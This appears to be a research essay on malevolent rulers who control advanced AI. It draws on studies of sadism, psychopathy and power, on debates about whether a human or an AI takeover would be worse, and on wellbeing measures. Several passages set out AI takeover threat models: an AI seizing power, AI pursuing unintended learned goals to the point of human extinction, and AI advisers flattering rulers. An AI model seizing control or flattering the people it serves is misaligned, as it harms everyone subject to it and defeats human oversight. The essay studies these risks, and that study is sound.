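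Sadism, the enjoyment of other people's suffering, would matter more than psychopathy in a ruler who had nothing to gain from hurting anyone. According to *Sadism and Personality Disorders*, around 7% of students report a mild, everyday form of it, and an estimated 2% to 5% of people get sexual pleasure from inflicting pain. People may hide such feelings from researchers, so the true figures could be higher. But someone who enjoys violent films, or who inflicts pain on a willing partner, may not want to hurt a stranger, so these figures don't show how many people would rule cruelly.

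### Whether people with these traits rise

Heads of government do not take personality tests, so most of the evidence about leaders comes from workplaces. Landay, Harms and Credé (2019), in *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?*, pooled research on psychopathy and leadership. Medical Xpress (2018) reported that they analysed 92 studies and found that people with psychopathic tendencies were "somewhat more likely to become leaders", but that the link was weak. In their own summary, Landay and Harms wrote that the average chief executive is unlikely to be a psychopath, but that organisations completely fail to screen out men with psychopathic tendencies when choosing leaders.

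Narcissists, who have an inflated sense of their own importance, also tend to become leaders. *Narcissism and Leadership*, which also pools earlier studies, attributes this to their being more outgoing, and reports no overall relationship between narcissism and how well people lead. Psychopathic traits are linked to some less powerful jobs as well as to powerful ones. Sanz-García and colleagues describe an online survey in which the ten British professions with the most psychopathic traits included priests and chefs as well as company chiefs and lawyers.

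Even a weak link between psychopathy and success could add up over the many contests people must win to reach the top. Suppose that 1.2% of people are psychopaths, and that they are 10% more likely than others to win each of five successive promotions. Psychopaths would make up 1.9% of the people at the top. If they were 50% more likely to win each time, they would make up 8.4%. Both advantages are invented, but the calculation shows that the rate of psychopathy among the few people who might control advanced AI could be far from the rate measured among middle managers.

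The workplace studies also leave out the step that matters most in a takeover, when people decide whether to take part. Most managers would presumably refuse to help overthrow a government. The few who agreed might differ from other managers much more than managers differ from their staff.

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, base their case on dictators instead. They argue that rulers with highly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits were involved in some of the greatest catastrophes in history, and that similar people with access to advanced AI could cause human extinction or suffering on an enormous scale. This reasoning may be circular, because the main evidence that a dead dictator was sadistic is often the cruelty that his sadism is supposed to explain. A fair test would also have to count malevolent leaders who did little harm and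 ordinary ones who did a great deal. Still, the argument does not require most dictators to be malevolent, since one malevolent ruler could be enough if control of AI lasts.

Their proposals include developing better ways to measure these traits. 80,000 Hours takes the problem seriously but knows of fewer good opportunities to work on it than on its top priorities.

### Cruelty for its own sake

Economic models and most historical cases concern people who hurt others to get something. Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013), in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, tested whether some people will do it for no reward at all. They offered 71 psychology students a choice of four unpleasant jobs: killing live bugs, helping to kill them, cleaning dirty toilets, or enduring pain from ice water. The killing machine was a modified coffee grinder that made a crunching sound, and the bugs had names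 such as Muffin and Tootsie. (A hidden barrier kept them from the blades.)

About 27% of the students chose to kill the bugs, and another 27% chose to help kill them. The odds of choosing to kill roughly doubled with each standard deviation of sadism. Among the more sadistic students, those who killed bugs reported more pleasure afterwards than those who did something else. Everyone had to choose something unpleasant, and many may have chosen the bugs because they disliked the toilet task more, so the 27% shouldn't be read as the share of people who are sadists.

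In a second experiment, another 71 students played a reaction game against a fictitious opponent. The winner of each round could blast the loser with noise, but the opponent always set the blast to zero. Students who scored high for sadism, psychopathy or narcissism gave stronger blasts when blasting took no effort. Other students had to count letters in pages of nonsense text before they could deliver a blast, and only those who scored high for sadism were willing to do this. This second group had only 39 members, so the finding needs to be confirmed in larger samples.

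Buckels and colleagues describe psychopaths as hurting people mainly for a practical purpose, and narcissists as doing so mainly when something threatens their ego. The distinction would matter if AI made rulers extremely rich. A psychopath who already had everything might have no reason to hurt anyone, though little would hold him back if he found one. A narcissist could still lash out at critics. Obedient AI would spare a sadist the effort that cruelty otherwise takes.

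Personality tests would probably not keep all such people out of power. In *Disentangling Counter-Empathy* (2025), sadism scores correlated at a little over 0.4 with people's stated willingness to inflict harm, so they accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in it. Anyone planning to seize power would also know how to answer an item such as "I enjoy hurting people".

### What happens when researchers hand out power

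Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues assigned power at random to study what it does to people who have not fought for it (*Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, 2015). In their first experiment, 162 Swiss business students became leaders and decided how to divide money between themselves and followers in the same room, who had no say. By default, a leader with one follower received 220 points and the follower received 190. The leader could instead give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or gain 50 while the follower lost 60. Some leaders had a fourth option, which was to gain 150 while the follower lost 180.

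The researchers varied power by giving leaders either one or three followers and either three or four options. The table shows the estimated probability that a leader chose an option that made him richer but the group as a whole poorer.

| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

The second experiment tested whether people would break a rule they had just endorsed. Before anyone knew who would lead, the students said what a responsible leader should do. About 81% chose the default and 3% chose the selfish option. The researchers then appointed 168 leaders, who made 15 decisions each. Some leaders gained two extra followers after the fifth decision and access to the very selfish option after the tenth. Among leaders who had not endorsed selfishness beforehand, 47% of those with little power never made a selfish choice during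 the last ten decisions, compared with 19% of those with more power.

Students who scored higher for honesty on a personality test behaved better at first, but power still affected them, and the researchers did not find that honesty weakened the effect. The effect of power was more than twice as large in students with high testosterone as in those with low testosterone. Mead (2018) suggested that a growing sense of entitlement might connect power with corruption, and predicted that power would increase narcissism most in people with high testosterone.

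Bendahan and colleagues explain the effect with a simple model. A leader who takes *x* units for himself gains *l* for each one. He also pays a psychological cost *c*(*p*) for every unit beyond *n*, the most that social norms allow. His satisfaction, starting from an endowment *L*, is

L + lx − c(p) × max(x − n, 0).

He goes beyond the norm only if *l* is greater than the cost *c*(*p*). The model assumes this cost falls as his power *p* rises, because powerful people pay less attention to the harm they do.

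The results fit that account, but they also fit a simpler one, in which leaders had the same conscience throughout and faced a stronger temptation. The researchers kept the leader's gain at five-sixths of the followers' total loss, so with three followers each victim lost less. The fourth option offered the leader three times the gain of the third. The simpler account might make little difference to people under a powerful ruler, since he would face strong temptations too, but it would mean that power had not changed his character.

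The stakes were also small. Leaders in the second experiment earned an average of $59, and nobody risked serious harm. The game took one session, after which the leaders went back to being students, subject to the same laws and teachers as their followers. They were anonymous, but they knew that researchers were recording every decision. The experiments show that randomly chosen people can behave worse within an hour or so of gaining a little power, but they can't show what happens to someone who holds enormous power for decades and answers to nobody.

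Other research on power is less reliable. Many experiments only asked people to imagine or remember having power. Bendahan and colleagues point out that imagining power is not the same as holding it, and that participants may guess what the researchers expect and act accordingly. Some findings from a well-known study of feeling powerful also failed to replicate. In that 2010 study of 42 people, Carney, Cuddy and Yap reported that those who held expansive postures for two minutes differed afterwards from those who held cramped ones in their hormones and willingness to take risks. In 2015, Ranehill and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 200 people. Those in expansive postures said they felt more powerful, but their hormones and behaviour did not change. Carney later said she no longer believed in the effect. These studies tested posture rather than authority over others, but the failed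 replication is a reason to give more weight to experiments with real money and real subordinates.

### Whether secure power would improve a ruler

In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), Herd accepts that competing for power makes people worse, but argues that holding it securely would make most of them better. He thinks most people wish others more good than harm and become cruel mainly when they feel threatened. Kings who lost power often risked torture and death for themselves and their families, but a ruler with an obedient superintelligence and no rivals would not have to fear this.

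Herd then argues that such a ruler would have decades or centuries to talk with an honest and extremely competent AI adviser, hear what his critics thought of him and notice contradictions in his own beliefs. He would be unlikely to bind himself to his early opinions, because that would limit his freedom. Most people would also rather be remembered as heroes than as villains if both were equally easy. Herd expects that most rulers would end up giving others wide freedom and a good life, while keeping vast resources for their own projects. Herd admits that reflection could make a ruler who started with bad values worse, by making those values more consistent without making them kinder.

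Herd puts the chance of good or very good outcomes under a single ruler at 90% to 99%, and the chance of very bad ones at 1% to 10%, though he stresses his uncertainty. But he also gives a 1% to 10% chance that a truly horrible person gains control. The two figures can be equal only if nearly every other ruler avoids a very bad outcome. Yet he lists ways in which a decent ruler could go wrong, such as never recognising that some AI systems can suffer. If 5% of likely rulers are horrible, and 10% of the rest make a terrible mistake that they never correct, the chance of a very bad outcome is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 14.5%.

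The experiments on students count somewhat against Herd. Those leaders had a little security, since they were anonymous and their followers could not retaliate, but this did not make them kinder. However, they could still make money by hurting people, and they had no time to reflect. In the model above, Herd expects *l*, the gain from wrongdoing, to fall almost to zero for a ruler who already has everything. The experimenters expect *c*(*p*), how much wrongdoing troubles his conscience, to fall as well. If both are right, the ruler's behaviour depends on which falls further.

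The AI adviser is another weak point. In his debate with Herd, cousin_it argues that rulers have always wanted yes-men and would not accept an AI that second-guessed them. His example is the US government's demand that the AI company Anthropic let it use the company's AI without restrictions. A flattering AI could let a ruler grow detached from other people and see them as less important or less real.

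Herd agrees that present AI systems flatter their users. But he argues that a superintelligence would have to be very good at telling truth from fantasy, so it would probably flatter a ruler only if asked to, and the ruler would remember having asked. Herd concedes that people avoid those who raise painful questions, and that this could lead rulers to order their AI to flatter them. An AI adviser would therefore help mainly rulers who already wanted to hear the truth.

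A commenter on the debate doubts that a ruler would reflect at all. People often examine their lives because something has gone wrong, and comfort makes them complacent, so a ruler with unlimited entertainment might never start. The commenter compares him to a three-year-old who gets everything he asks for and faces difficulty only when he requests it, and few people would expect such a child to grow into the best version of himself.

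Having centuries to think would not solve this problem if the ruler could do something irreversible first. Suppose that each year he has a 1% chance of beginning serious moral reflection and a 3% chance of doing something that permanently prevents it, such as altering his own mind so that he never feels doubt. The probability that he ever reflects is 1/(1 + 3), or 25%, however long he lives. If the second chance were only 0.1% a year, the probability would be 91%. Herd's long-run optimism is therefore justified only if irreversible mistakes are much less likely than serious reflection.

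Herd replied to the commenter that a ruler would not have to change his values, only tell the AI to make people's lives better, and that most people care enough about others to do that. This simpler argument no longer depends on power improving anyone. But if the ruler's original values decide the outcome, the evidence on who reaches power becomes much more important, and Herd agrees that malevolent people are overrepresented among those who do.

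In a separate online discussion, a commenter guessed that more than half of the general population are already cruel or spiteful or would be corrupted by power on this scale, and that more than half of the rest would ruin the future despite good intentions. That leaves less than a quarter who would rule well, compared with Herd's guess of 90% or more. No experiment comes close to settling the question, so neither figure deserves much confidence.

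### What a secure ruler might want from other people

Another commenter on the debate pointed out that many people today are already safe and healthy but still worry about their reputation, and that a dictator might control culture to protect his. Herd agreed that concern for reputation would still be a powerful motive, but thought it would cause much less stress than the threat of torture. He thought it might even help, because the simplest way to be popular is to give people what they want.

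Rulers who want admiration or rank have a reason to keep other people alive, unless machines could provide those things. Commenters on Davidson's essay about human and AI takeover disagree about whether machines could. One argues that AI companions could be funnier, more attractive and friendlier than any human, so an uncaring dictator might replace his subjects with them. Another suspects that most people would still prefer humans, whether they want unconditional love or want everyone to cower in fear. If the second commenter is right, status-seeking makes extinction less likely, but the survivors might not be glad to be alive.

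The welfare of a ruler's subjects would depend on the kind of status the ruler wanted. Herd thinks that praise loses much of its appeal when people have no choice about giving it. That would encourage a ruler to earn it, but kings who required their subjects to bow seem to have found forced respect satisfying. With advanced technology, a ruler might also alter people's minds so that their admiration was sincere. One optimist in these discussions imagines a luxurious utopia whose inhabitants the ruler has brainwashed to feel grateful to him. Many readers would find that horrifying, but the inhabitants might have very high welfare. A ruler who wanted to be feared would have to keep people frightened, and their lives would be much worse.

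A sadist who controlled AI might still leave most people alone if he only wanted suffering he could watch. If he tortured a new victim every hour, he would reach 8,760 people a year, or about one in 900,000 of a population of eight billion. Those people would suffer terribly, but average welfare would hardly change. If he also wanted people to suffer when he wasn't watching, his AI could inflict suffering on everybody. Studies of everyday sadism involve one victim at a time, so they are little help in estimating how many people would want that.

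Herd suggests that a small, cooperative group would be safer than one ruler, because its members' wishes would partly cancel out. If each of five rulers independently had a 5% chance of being a sadist, the chance that at least three were sadists, and so could outvote the rest, would be about 0.1%. But the chance of at least one sadist would be 23%, so sharing power reduces the danger only if no member can push out the others. People who plot together may also have similar characters, which would make a sadistic majority more likely than 0.1%.

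### Human rulers and AI rulers

This evidence concerns human rulers, but the alternative to them might be an AI system that seized power for itself. Davidson leans towards thinking this would be less bad. He argues that evolution and everyday life have often rewarded people for selfishness, while developers can reward AI systems for being helpful and honest and can monitor them much more closely. He also thinks AI is less likely than human rulers to want revenge or enjoy cruelty. He acknowledges that future AI systems may be trained mostly on automated tasks that reward productivity, which could leave them less kind than the systems he knew in early 2025.

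A human or AI that took over the world would not be typical. An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose a score measures how good someone's values are. Human scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. AI scores have a higher mean of 1, but a much larger standard deviation of 3, because people know less about what AI systems will want. Only those with a score below −1 are willing to seize power.

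For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average score below a threshold *t* is

μ − σ × φ(z)/Φ(z), where z = (t − μ)/σ.

φ(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*, and Φ(*z*) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of *z*. For humans, *z* is −1 and the average is 0 − 0.242/0.159, or about −1.5. For AI systems, *z* is −0.67 and the average is 1 − 3 × 0.319/0.252, or about −2.8.

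| | Mean of all | Standard deviation | Share below −1 | Mean of those below −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0 | 1 | 16% | −1.5 |
| AI systems | 1 | 3 | 25% | −2.8 |

The group with better values on average therefore produces the worse rulers. This happens because AI scores vary so much. If they had the same standard deviation as human scores, the average AI ruler would score −1.4, slightly better than the average human ruler. The average AI ruler becomes worse than the average human ruler once the AI standard deviation exceeds about 1.25.

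Davidson uses a graph to present a similar argument and then corrects it. He says that whether someone seizes power depends mostly on their respect for laws, property and other people's freedom, and only partly on how good their long-term aims are. Someone with admirable aims might take over because they think the ends justify the means, while a selfish person might never consider it. Similarly, an AI takeover would show that developers had failed to make the system accept human control, but it would be weaker evidence that they had failed to give it good values.

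This correction can change the result. Suppose that 16% of humans and 25% of AI systems would seize power, as before, but these are now the ones with the least respect for rules. If respect for rules has a correlation of 0.3 with good values in both groups, the average score is 0.3 × (−1.5), or about −0.5, for human rulers and 1 + 0.3 × (−3.8), or about −0.1, for AI rulers. The AI is again the better ruler, as it would be for any correlation below about 0.44.

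Nobody has measured this correlation for either group, and it may differ between them. Davidson suspects that the humans who seized power would be self-obsessed people with dark traits, which implies a fairly strong correlation among humans and supports his conclusion. But he notes that such people often behave badly for practical reasons, and might behave better once they were secure in their position and had plenty of everything.

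Commenters on Davidson's essay question his optimism about AI values. One points out that AI systems trained by trial and error have often learned goals quite different from the ones their developers intended. The commenter also argues that an AI takeover is much more likely than a human one to end in human extinction, because almost no competent person wants everybody dead, while an AI might kill everyone in pursuing unintended goals.

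Another commenter answers that no human has ever had enough power to test this. If Hitler could have replaced anyone he chose with a machine, he might have killed more than 95% of humanity and left the survivors almost no power. The first commenter still sees a great difference between that and extinction, because survivors might one day change their world. But this hope is weakest under a ruler who has nothing to fear from his subjects, and Herd's argument requires such a ruler.

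## Measurements of wellbeing and when the average falls below zero

If a secure ruler kept billions of people alive, extinction would have been better for them only if their lives fell below the zero point. Researchers can't observe that point directly, so they have asked people how satisfied they would have to be for life to be worth living, and how many years of healthy life they would give up to avoid an illness.

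### Where people put the zero point

Many surveys ask people to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. Dupret and Plant (2026), in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*, collected eight estimates of where zero welfare lies on such a scale. They range from 0.56 to 6.05, largely because the researchers asked different questions.

| What researchers asked about | People asked | Zero point |
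|---|---|---|
| The level at which life is worse than dying | 70 in Ghana and Kenya | 0.56 |
| The level at which life is no longer worth living | 79 in the UK | 1.26 |
| Years of life people would trade for better ones | 75 in the UK | 2.00 |
| Policies that save people from dying | 1,800 in Brazil, China and the UK | 2.39 |
| The level at which they would rather be alive than dead | 35, probably in the UK | 2.49 |
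| Policies that save people from non-existence | The same 1,800 | 2.54 |
| The level at which they are neither satisfied nor dissatisfied | 128 in the UK | 5.30 |
| The lowest acceptable level for living another year | 101, probably in the UK | 6.05 |

The average of all eight is 2.82, but the two highest figures come from questions about a middling or acceptable life. The other six figures come from questions closer to the comparison with extinction, and they average about 1.9. The Happier Lives Institute, a wellbeing research group, asked both kinds of question in one pilot study. Respondents put "neither satisfied nor dissatisfied" at 5.3 but were indifferent between being alive and being dead at 1.3. People seem to think that a life can be quite unsatisfactory and still worth having.

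British government guidance cites a zero point of 2, which comes from the survey of 75 people by Peasgood and colleagues. Dupret and Plant advise against relying on that figure because the survey paper is not available anywhere, the sample is small, and trading years of life is a method from health economics that may not suit a wellbeing scale. But the survey of 1,800 people gave only slightly higher figures, so 2 is a reasonable working assumption for life satisfaction.

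The choice of zero point affects how much a good life is worth, as well as whether a bleak one is worth living. Someone who lives another 30 years at 7 out of 10 gains 60 units of welfare if zero is at 5, and 150 if it is at 2.

Dupret and Plant explain why no choice of zero point is fully satisfactory. Putting it in the middle of the scale looks natural but implies that saving the lives of many people alive today would be bad for them. Putting it at the bottom implies that no life, even one of constant agony, could be worse than none, because the scale has no negative answers. A number in between avoids both problems but has no theory to justify it. The right answer may depend on what welfare is. If it is happiness, zero is the point at which a person is neither happy nor unhappy on balance, perhaps 5 on a happiness scale. If it is a person's own judgement of their life, people may be entitled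 to choose their own zero. The two views could agree if people expect someone with a life satisfaction of 2 to have about as much happiness as unhappiness.

Analysts usually also assume that every step on the scale is the same size, that two people who answer 4 are equally well off, and that an answer of 4 means the same thing years later. Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence against the simple validity of life satisfaction scales*, interviewed 100 people at length about how they chose their numbers, and concluded that researchers cannot take these assumptions for granted. The last assumption is especially doubtful under a lasting hierarchy, because its subjects might never have known any other life to compare with their own.

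### Health states rated worse than death

Health economists ask about more specific kinds of suffering. The EQ-5D questionnaire covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Its newer version has five levels of severity for each, which makes 5⁵ = 3,125 possible health states. Researchers then ask members of the public how good or bad these states would be. On the resulting scale, as NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) explains, 0 represents dead and 1 represents perfect health. (NICE is the body that assesses treatments for England's health service.)

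The main method is the time trade-off. If someone thinks 10 years in a certain state is only as good as 7 years in perfect health, the state has a value of 0.7. If they would rather die at once than live in it, the interviewer asks how much healthy life would make up for it. In the original British study, a person might accept 4 years in a terrible state only if 6 healthy years followed. Then 4*v* + 6 × 1 = 0, so the state's value *v* is −1.5. The researchers compressed the negative values so that none fell below −1, which would turn −1.5 into −0.6. The scale can therefore show that people think a state is worse than death, but it does not reliably show how much worse.

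*A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026) is based on interviews with 1,200 adults, each of whom valued 10 states. It gives the worst state, with extreme problems in all five areas, a value of −0.567, close to the −0.594 found in the 1990s. *Psychometric properties of the PROMIS Preference score (PROPr)* gives an American value of −0.573 for the worst state. *Predicting EQ-5D-5L crosswalk from the PROMIS-29 profile* gives −0.530 for France but only −0.205 for Germany.

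Estimates vary more for how many health states are worse than death. About a third of the states were rated that way in the older British values, but Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Valuing health‐related quality of life*, found only 5.1% when they interviewed 996 people in England. NICE does not recommend those English values, because independent reviewers raised concerns about the data and the statistical model. According to the Office of Health Economics' *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, pain is still what people most want to avoid in the 2026 values, and anxiety and depression count for more than they did in the 1990s. A regime that ruled by torture and terror would cause pain, anxiety and depression.

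People in such states often judge their own lives more favourably than the public does. Bernfort, Gerdle and colleagues (2018), in *People in states worse than dead*, surveyed 6,611 Swedes aged 65 and over, and found 115 whose health was rated worse than death under the older British values. About 45% of this group said they were happy or fairly happy, and fewer than 15% were very dissatisfied with their lives. The researchers suggest that ill people learn to cope in ways that healthy people do not foresee. The group was small, and the very worst off may not have returned a postal questionnaire, but the result is a reason for caution in judging from outside that somebody's life is not worth living.

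Few people in a free and fairly rich country score below zero on this measure. *EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026) applied the new values to a 2017 survey of 7,169 adults and found that 1.2% scored below zero. Even those who described their health as very bad averaged 0.243. The survey covered only private households, so it left out prisons and care homes.

Some health economists want to stop comparing health states with death. *Drop Dead* (2020) argues that a treatment's benefit can be measured without drawing a line between states better and worse than death. Raising a patient from −0.2 to 0.3 is a gain of 0.5, and so is raising her from 0.3 to 0.8. This works for treatments because the zero point cancels out when one value is subtracted from the other, but it doesn't cancel out when the alternative is that nobody exists.

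### The lowest national averages

The World Happiness Report ranks countries by where people place their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. In the 2026 edition, *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026) averages the answers from 2023 to 2025 for 147 countries. Afghanistan came last at 1.446, and Afghan women averaged 1.26. Sierra Leone (3.251), Malawi (3.284) and Zimbabwe (3.346) had the next lowest averages.

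The table shows what these averages imply for different zero points. It treats the ladder and life satisfaction as the same scale. *Inequality of wellbeing* reports that answers to the two questions are very closely correlated, though their zero points could still differ.

| Assumed zero point | Afghanistan | Sierra Leone | Countries with a negative average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | +0.89 | +2.69 | 0 |
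| 1.26 | +0.19 | +1.99 | 0 |
| 2.00 | −0.55 | +1.25 | 1 |
| 2.82 | −1.37 | +0.43 | 1 |
| 5.00 | −3.55 | −1.75 | 46 |

If the zero point is anywhere between 1.5 and 3.2, only Afghanistan has negative average wellbeing. If it is 5, so do India, Pakistan, Nigeria and 43 other countries. Anyone who puts zero at 5 and treats extinction as neutral would have to say that India's present population would be better off never having lived, which few Indians would accept.

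Many people can have wellbeing below zero in a country whose average is above zero. *Global life satisfaction distribution* estimates their share by modelling how answers are spread around each country's average. If answers in a country with an average of 3.25 followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5, about 31% of people would be below 2. The analysis also cites the philosopher William MacAskill's warning that the scale is relative, which makes the neutral point hard to interpret.

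Helliwell and colleagues also calculate a score for an imaginary country called Dystopia, which has the world's lowest national averages for income, healthy life expectancy, social support, freedom and generosity, and the worst for corruption. Its score is 1.16, a little below Afghanistan's. A permanent regime as bad as Dystopia would have a slightly negative average if zero is at about 2, but a positive one if zero is at 0.56.

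The statistical model behind Dystopia gives a rough idea of what average wellbeing might be in a rich tyranny. Making everyone a hundred times richer would raise the average by 0.297 × ln(100), or about 1.4 points. Cutting the share of people satisfied with their freedom from 80% to 10% would lower it by 1.1. If people also stopped trusting one another, and the share with someone to count on fell from 80% to 40%, the average would drop by another 1.1. The net effect would be a drop of about 0.8 points, so a country that started at 6 would still be above 5. These are correlations among existing countries, and a regime with total control of its people could be far outside the range in which they hold.

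### Life under repression, in prison and in forced labour

Several authoritarian countries have high averages. Saudi Arabia's is 6.817, almost the same as the United States', while Viet Nam's is 6.428 and China's is 6.074. India has had competitive elections for most of the time since independence, but its average is 4.536. Most people in a stable autocracy spend most days working, eating and seeing their families, and the government may interfere little with this as long as they stay out of politics.

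The end of a repressive regime doesn't always make people more satisfied at first. In *Lost in transition* (2009), Richard Easterlin found that life satisfaction in the former communist countries of Europe fell sharply in the early 1990s, when many people lost secure jobs and public services, and then recovered. The five countries with the largest gains since 2006–2010 in the World Happiness Report are all in Central and Eastern Europe. Political freedom may have contributed to these gains, but so did rising incomes.

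Of the countries in these data, Afghanistan is the closest to a coercive hierarchy with a large subject class. Since the Taliban returned to power in 2021, they have barred girls from secondary school and women from most jobs, and have severely restricted where women can go without a male relative. But Afghanistan was already last in the 2020 ranking, after decades of war and poverty. If the survey interviewed similar numbers of men and women, Afghan women score less than half a point below Afghan men, so women's legal position explains only part of the country's low average. It may explain more than this comparison suggests, because men can suffer when their wives and daughters lose freedom or income.

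Surveys of prisoners provide evidence about the mental health of people who cannot leave. Fazel and Seewald (2012), in *Severe mental illness in 33,588 prisoners worldwide*, combined surveys from 24 countries and found major depression in about 10% of male prisoners and 14% of female ones. These rates are high, but most prisoners did not have major depression. Many had been ill before prison, so confinement did not cause every case.

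In *Solitary confinement and risk of self-harm among jail inmates*, Kaba and colleagues (2014) found that 7% of admissions to New York City's jails involved time in solitary confinement, but the people in that group accounted for just over half of all acts of self-harm. Jails sometimes put people in solitary because they are already disturbed, and some prisoners may hurt themselves to get out of it. The finding is still some evidence that a society of isolated prisoners would be much worse than one of people who merely could not leave.

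The International Labour Organization estimated that 27.6 million people were in forced labour in 2021. No survey measures how a representative sample of them rate their lives. Kiss and colleagues (2015), in *Health of men, women, and children in post-trafficking services in Cambodia, Thailand, and Vietnam*, interviewed about 1,000 people who had escaped or been rescued. About 61% had symptoms of depression, 39% had symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder, and 5% had attempted suicide in the previous month. People who reach such services may have suffered more than other forced labourers, or may have been luckier.

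The rarity of suicide is weak evidence that nearly all lives are worth living, because people who want to die may be afraid of pain, worried about their families or forbidden by their religion. People in power can also stop them. Captains of slave ships rigged nets along the sides to keep captives from jumping overboard, and a ruler with automated surveillance could prevent suicide far more reliably.

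### Adaptation, fear and missing answers

People adapt to misfortune, but not completely. In *Lottery winners and accident victims* (1978), Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman asked 29 people paralysed in accidents to rate their happiness from 0 to 5. The paralysed group averaged 2.96, compared with 3.82 for a control group, a smaller gap than many people would expect. In *Long-term disability is associated with lasting changes in subjective well-being* (2007), Richard Lucas followed people over many years and found that those who became disabled had a lasting fall in life satisfaction.

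When an oppressed person rates her life more highly over time, her life may feel better to her, or she may expect less and give the same misery a higher score. Amartya Sen has argued that deprived people often learn to want only what they can get, so their satisfaction understates what they lack. This problem is most serious if welfare consists of more than feelings. If only feelings matter, real adaptation makes the subjects of a lasting regime better off, but researchers could mistake lower expectations for adaptation. People may also find it harder to get used to constant pain and unpredictable punishment than to poverty or a low position.

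People asked about their wellbeing may also be afraid to tell the truth. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland, described in his 1845 *Narrative* how one of the many people owned by the wealthy Colonel Lloyd met him on a road without recognising him. Lloyd asked the man how his master treated him, and the man said badly. A few weeks later, the man was chained and sold to a slave trader. Douglass wrote that, for this reason, enslaved people nearly always told strangers they were contented.

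Researchers can measure some of this fear with a list experiment. They show one group several harmless statements and ask how many, but not which, they agree with. A second group sees the same list plus a sensitive statement. The difference between the groups' average counts estimates the share of people who agree with the sensitive statement, without anyone having to reveal their own view. Robinson and Tannenberg (2019), in *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states*, did this in China and found that direct questions overstated support for the government by about 25 percentage points.

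The ladder question is safer to answer honestly because it doesn't mention the government. But Gallup, the polling company that collects the data, interviews people face to face in poorer countries, and someone who fears informers may not want to tell a stranger that life is terrible. If fear raised China's average by one point, the true figure would be about 5.1, still well above 2. Fear could hide an average below 2 only in countries that already score low, or where people lie much more.

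The ranking's 147 countries do not include the most closed states, North Korea, Eritrea and Turkmenistan, so its lowest score may not be the lowest in the world. Household surveys also miss prisoners, and no survey includes people the regime has killed. If a regime starved a tenth of its people to death, the country's average score could be higher after the famine than during it, because the hungriest people would have died and would no longer be counted.

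A single number for satisfaction can also hide short periods of intense suffering. *How to quantify global human suffering?*, by OPIS, an organisation that works to prevent intense suffering, describes a pilot survey that asked people how much of a year they spent at different levels of suffering, separately from their life satisfaction. A prisoner whom guards torture for two hours a day might be at −30 during those hours and at +2 for the other 22. Her average would be (22 × 2 − 2 × 30)/24, or about −0.7, although she spent most of her waking life above zero.

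### When the average turns negative

Whatever the true zero point is, simple arithmetic can show how many people would have to fall below it, and how far. In a society where a ruling share *s* has an average welfare of *r* and everyone else has an average of *x*, the overall average is

sr + (1 − s)x.

The average is negative when *x* is less than −*sr*/(1 − *s*). If the rulers make up 0.1% of the population and have a welfare of 10, the threshold is −0.001 × 10/0.999, or about −0.01, so their welfare barely affects whether the average is negative. If the ruled were at −1, the rulers would need an average welfare of 999 to bring the overall average to zero, which no present human seems capable of.

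Rulers' welfare has more weight in the average if most of their subjects die. If rulers made up half of the survivors, the ruled would need an average welfare below −10 to make the overall average negative. A ruler could therefore raise average welfare by killing everyone who was miserable, so a positive average does not prove that a regime has treated people well.

The ruled would probably not all live alike. If a fraction *f* of them are at −*d* and the rest are at +*u*, their average is (1 − *f*)*u* − *fd*, which is negative when

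f > u/(u + d).

With *u* = 2 and *d* = 8, the average falls below zero once more than 20% of the ruled are in the worse group. If *u* is 4 instead, perhaps because the regime is rich, the threshold rises to one third.

The result depends heavily on *d*, which surveys measure badly. If zero wellbeing is set at 2 on a 0-to-10 scale, the lowest possible score is only 2 points below zero, so the scale can't record a *d* of 8. The EQ-5D gives the worst health state a value of −0.567 and the average English adult 0.891. If these numbers were right for a tyranny, more than 0.891/(0.891 + 0.567), or 61%, of people would have to be in the worst state for average wellbeing to fall below zero. But respondents could not give any state a value much below −1, and none of the questions was about torture. Some people would not accept a day of torture in return for 50 ordinary good days. For them, *d* is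 more than 50 times *u*, and the average could fall below zero if 2% of the population were being tortured.

The size of the worst-off group has varied across historical cases. For the average to fall to zero, the worst-off must be (1 − *f*)/*f* times as far below zero as the others are above it. The last column gives this ratio.

| Worst-off group | Share of the population | Ratio of *d* to *u* needed for a negative average |
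|---|---|---|
| North Korean political prisoners, 2014 | About 0.4% | 249 |
| Enslaved people in the United States, 1860 | About 13% | 7 |
| Enslaved people in Jamaica, 1834 | At least 80% | 0.25 or less |

North Korea's camps alone would almost certainly not make the country's average welfare negative unless the average outside them was already close to zero. Jamaica's average would have been negative if enslaved people's average welfare was more than a quarter as far below zero as everyone else's was above it. Camps for a few dissidents can be horrifying without making the average negative, but an economy in which most people are captive workers has no large happy group to offset their suffering.

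### Digital minds and animals

Rulers of an automated economy might own many more working computer systems than there are people. If some of those systems are digital minds, counting only humans could give the wrong answer. With *n* digital minds per human and an average human welfare of *h*, the overall average is negative when the digital minds average less than −*h*/*n*. If there are 100 digital minds per human and humans average +5, that threshold is −0.05, so slight misery among the digital minds would outweigh very good human lives.

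Conversely, if the humans were at −5, digital minds averaging just above +0.05 would make the total positive. Anyone who thinks it absurd to call that a good future for its human subjects has a reason to report the two groups separately.

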